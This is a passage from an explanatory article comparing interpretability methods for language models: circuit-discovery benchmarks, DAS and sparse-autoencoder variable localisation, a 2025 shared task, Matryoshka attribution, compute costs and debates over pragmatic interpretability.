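Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask learning work best. A mask-learning method trains weights that set how much of each edge to keep. The evidence for attribution is broader, because integrated gradients over edges did well on most of the eleven combinations. The one mask method needed too much memory for the larger models, so it ran on only the three combinations in the table, and it fell well behind on multiple choice.

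An estimate can do better than the exact effect of patching each edge. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow. They also point out that exact patching measures edges one at a time, whereas the test replaces many edges together. Attribution patching also scores edges separately, but integrated gradients computes gradients at points where many activations have already changed, which may bring it closer to the conditions of the test.

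Some of the rankings reflect how the test was designed. Methods that score whole components did badly partly because the test counts all of a component's outgoing edges as part of the circuit, which makes the circuit large. Methods that used counterfactual activations to find circuits had an advantage over those that used average activations, because the test uses counterfactual activations too.

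### Networks with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary model, so a good score shows only that a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. To test a method against a known circuit, researchers can build a network that follows a chosen algorithm. Tracr, for example, compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. Conmy and colleagues' search recovered the circuits of two Tracr networks, but only when it replaced activations with zeros.

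InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), is a set of networks with known circuits. Following its approach, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to do the indirect-object task using a circuit they had specified. The last column of the table gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge in that circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The best method scored 0.81, so it still put about one pair in five in the wrong order. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but scored 0.28, so it usually ranked the true edges below the others. Attribution patching with average activations scored 0.78 on the known circuit, better than the version with counterfactual activations, but its CMD on GPT-2 was worse, at 0.29 against 0.03.

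A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour well even if the method that found it is poor at recovering a known mechanism. One built network cannot show how often this happens, and the random ranking's score of 0.44 suggests that small differences are noise. Networks with known circuits also tend to perform simple tasks. Repeating the test on many such networks, with the same number of examples for every method, would show whether exact patching is unreliable.

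### Which methods found the variables

For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, and the counterfactual prompt labels them P, Q, R and S, with Q correct. Swapping the counterfactual's value into the base run should make the model answer B if the method has located the model's representation of the position, and Q if it has located that of the letter.

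Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of dividing up a layer's activations. A learned mask selected which neurons (the individual numbers in an activation vector), principal components or sparse autoencoder features to swap, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learned its own directions. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama as a percentage, averaged over layers.

| What they swapped | Answer position | Answer letter | Carried one in addition | Country of a city |
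|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 | 94 | 54 | 58 |
| Neurons | 66 | 86 | 47 | 53 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 80 | 38 | 50 |
| Principal components | 53 | 65 | 37 | 48 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 77 | 35 | 47 |

Across all tasks and models, DAS outperformed neurons in 17 of 18 such averages. With each method at its best layer, DAS did better in 13 cases, tied in one and did worse in four. Neurons outperformed sparse autoencoder features in all 16 averages available for both. With each at its best layer, the features did better than neurons in three cases, by one percentage point each time.

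DAS had an advantage over the autoencoders because it learned its directions from the proposed algorithm's predictions. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper reference point for the unsupervised methods. Comparing neurons with autoencoder features is fairer, since the same kind of mask selected both. The result of that comparison counts against using the tested autoencoders to isolate a variable that a researcher has already named. It doesn't test whether they are useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought of.

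No method did well on the carried one in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries a one and answers 42. Replacing that carry with the "no carry" from 30 + 47 should change the answer to 32. Accuracy was at chance for Gemma and only slightly encouraging for Llama. The models may store the carry in a non-linear form, or they may not carry at all. Ameisen and colleagues' account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 has no carrying step.

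### Results from the 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which four teams submitted ten methods. The best circuit entry on CPR averaged the scores of four existing methods. Its CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 was 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for integrated gradients with varied inputs.

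Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of the data and negative on others, so it filtered out such edges. Its method had some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple choice in Llama it scored a poor 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. No entry was best on both measures.

On the variable track, one team added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama, the simpler version raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. A more flexible version did about equally well. The simpler version did not help with the carried one, scoring 53% compared with 54% for DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible alignments can find variables that the model doesn't contain, as happened with the untrained Pythia models. Running the same entries on untrained copies of Llama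 would show how much of the gain comes from the alignment itself.

### Matryoshka attribution

The largest reported gain so far comes from Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their method learns a ranking of components by trial:

1. Give every component a score s of zero.
2. Pick a random number k of components to keep.
3. Turn the scores into weights α = σ(s + c), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c makes the weights add up to k.
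4. Run the model with each component set to α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its counterfactual value.
5. Adjust the scores to favour the correct answer, and repeat from step 2.

For the two hidden neurons of the two-path network, k is always 1. Both weights start at one half, so the output is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1. Shifting weight from h2 to h1 raises the output towards 4, so the method ranks h1 first. In a larger network, varying k produces one ranking that works for circuits of every size, with each circuit contained in the next larger one.

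The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that after one ordinary gradient step, the average scores are integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, minus their mean. Further training improves performance. On the validation data for whole components, CPR averaged 1.33 without learning and 2.06 with it.

They also argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply, because the scores are neither complete nor linear. They are not complete because adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. More importantly, the user chooses the task and the method optimises for it, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

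According to Arora and colleagues, the version that ranks edges leads the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, it beat integrated gradients on all 12 combinations of model and task (they count addition and subtraction as separate tasks).

A CPR of 5.6 does not mean that the circuits are 5.6 times as faithful in the ordinary sense. It means that, averaged over circuit sizes, they favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. The definitions imply that for any one set of circuits

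CMD ≥ CPR − 1

so circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 have an average CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking. Researchers can use different circuits for the two measures. In the shared task's tables, integrated gradients scored a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for indirect objects in Gemma, which no single set of circuits could do. Matryoshka attribution might also do well on CMD with other circuits or a different training goal, but its CPR can't show that.

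Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others, and large circuits contribute most of the area that CPR measures. They therefore propose "compactness", which counts how often the circuit scores the correct answer higher and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. For whole components, their method averaged 0.47 on the test set, and integrated gradients with ten steps also got 0.47, but on the validation set. Their method therefore has a very large lead when the aim is to strengthen an answer, but only a small one when the aim is to preserve the answer with few parts.

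The learned rankings carried over between some related tasks. In Llama, the same two attention heads ranked near the top for subtraction, addition and a task about months. Earlier research had linked these heads to arithmetic.

### What the methods cost

Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, but Arora and colleagues counted passes through the model for their tests on whole components:

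| Method | Passes per task | CPR lead of Matryoshka attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100 to 1,000 backward | 1.60 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000 to 10,000 backward | 0.77 |
| Mask learning, one circuit size | 3,000 backward | 0.44 |
| Mask learning, many circuit sizes | About 25,000 backward | 0.21 |
| Patching each component separately | 63,000 to 144,000 forward | 0.92 |
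| Matryoshka attribution | 500 backward | – |

Training a separate mask for each circuit size came closest, but took about 50 times as much compute. Matryoshka attribution needed 5,000 passes for edges. These figures are for a whole dataset, whereas an input gradient explains one prediction in a single backward pass.

All the methods in the table need access to the model's activations, and most need gradients, whereas occlusion and LIME need neither. Attribution graphs built with transcoders also require training the substitute network before anyone can trace a prompt.

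Besides passes through the model, these methods need someone to write the counterfactual prompts, which largely determine what a method finds. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than over the other name in the sentence. DAS also needs a proposed algorithm, and Mueller and colleagues had to choose which token positions to search.

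A finished circuit still needs labels. ADAG, an earlier system by Arora and colleagues, automates most of the labeling, but a person chooses the number of groups.

Labels based on a few nearby words would take less work to produce but would often be misleading. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama. Input-attribution methods avoid much of the labelling work because they score words and table columns, which already have names.

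### Tests with people

None of these benchmarks measures whether an explanation helps a person. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this for input scores and found that LIME helped crowd workers pick the better classifier and helped students notice that a classifier relied on snow. These experiments measured decisions that a user might face, but they compared LIME with no explanation or with simpler input scores, not with a circuit.

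Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues in which concepts interpreted from a model helped chess grandmasters improve. This suggests that people can learn from a network's internal representations, but those concepts are not causal graphs. ADAG tests its descriptions with language models, so its scores don't measure what a person could do with the descriptions.

A direct test would ask similar groups of people to find the same planted faults, giving each group input scores, a labelled circuit, both or neither. Some faults should involve which inputs the model uses, such as reliance on snow, and others how it processes them, such as a faulty backup component. If the circuit helped only with processing faults, the extra work it requires would be worthwhile for engineers but not for most users.

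### Which comparisons are fair

Both versions of integrated gradients in the benchmark score edges inside the model, although the name may lead readers to expect a list of influential words. One version gradually changes the input from one prompt to the other, and the second varies activations. The benchmark therefore compares ways of building a causal graph, and attribution is one of them.

Tests comparing input scores with graphs have usually converted the graph into a heatmap first, as Ahmad and colleagues did, which discards its arrows. Testing how well each method predicts the effect of removing a hidden component would be just as one-sided, because input scores contain no such prediction.

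A fair comparison needs a task that both kinds of explanation could help with, such as finding a fault or predicting errors on new data. It should also measure the effort and computation each explanation takes, and include the simplest alternative, which is often to change the input and run the model again.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for "pragmatic interpretability", which judges research by measurable progress on useful tasks. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should work towards measurable proxies instead of trying to use a model's internals "to understand or explain behaviour". On this view, input scores and causal graphs can be compared directly, and a heatmap that takes little compute is better than an elaborate circuit if only the heatmap finds the fault.

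By this standard, some benchmark wins also seem less important, because few users need a circuit that favours the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, unless they want to strengthen the behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues don't dismiss the pragmatic view, but they reply that success on a proxy doesn't show when it will carry over to new conditions, and that causal inference provides tools for working this out. They give two examples of failure. A probe can accurately predict a property from a direction in the activations even when pushing the activations along that direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Removing a circuit can suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but fail when the prompts change.

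A pragmatist could rightly propose a harder test with new prompts and conditions. A causal account of why a method works can help researchers choose those conditions by suggesting which changes might break the method. Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier did well on test posts but relied on message headers. Knowing this, a researcher could test it on text without headers, such as the websites where it did poorly.
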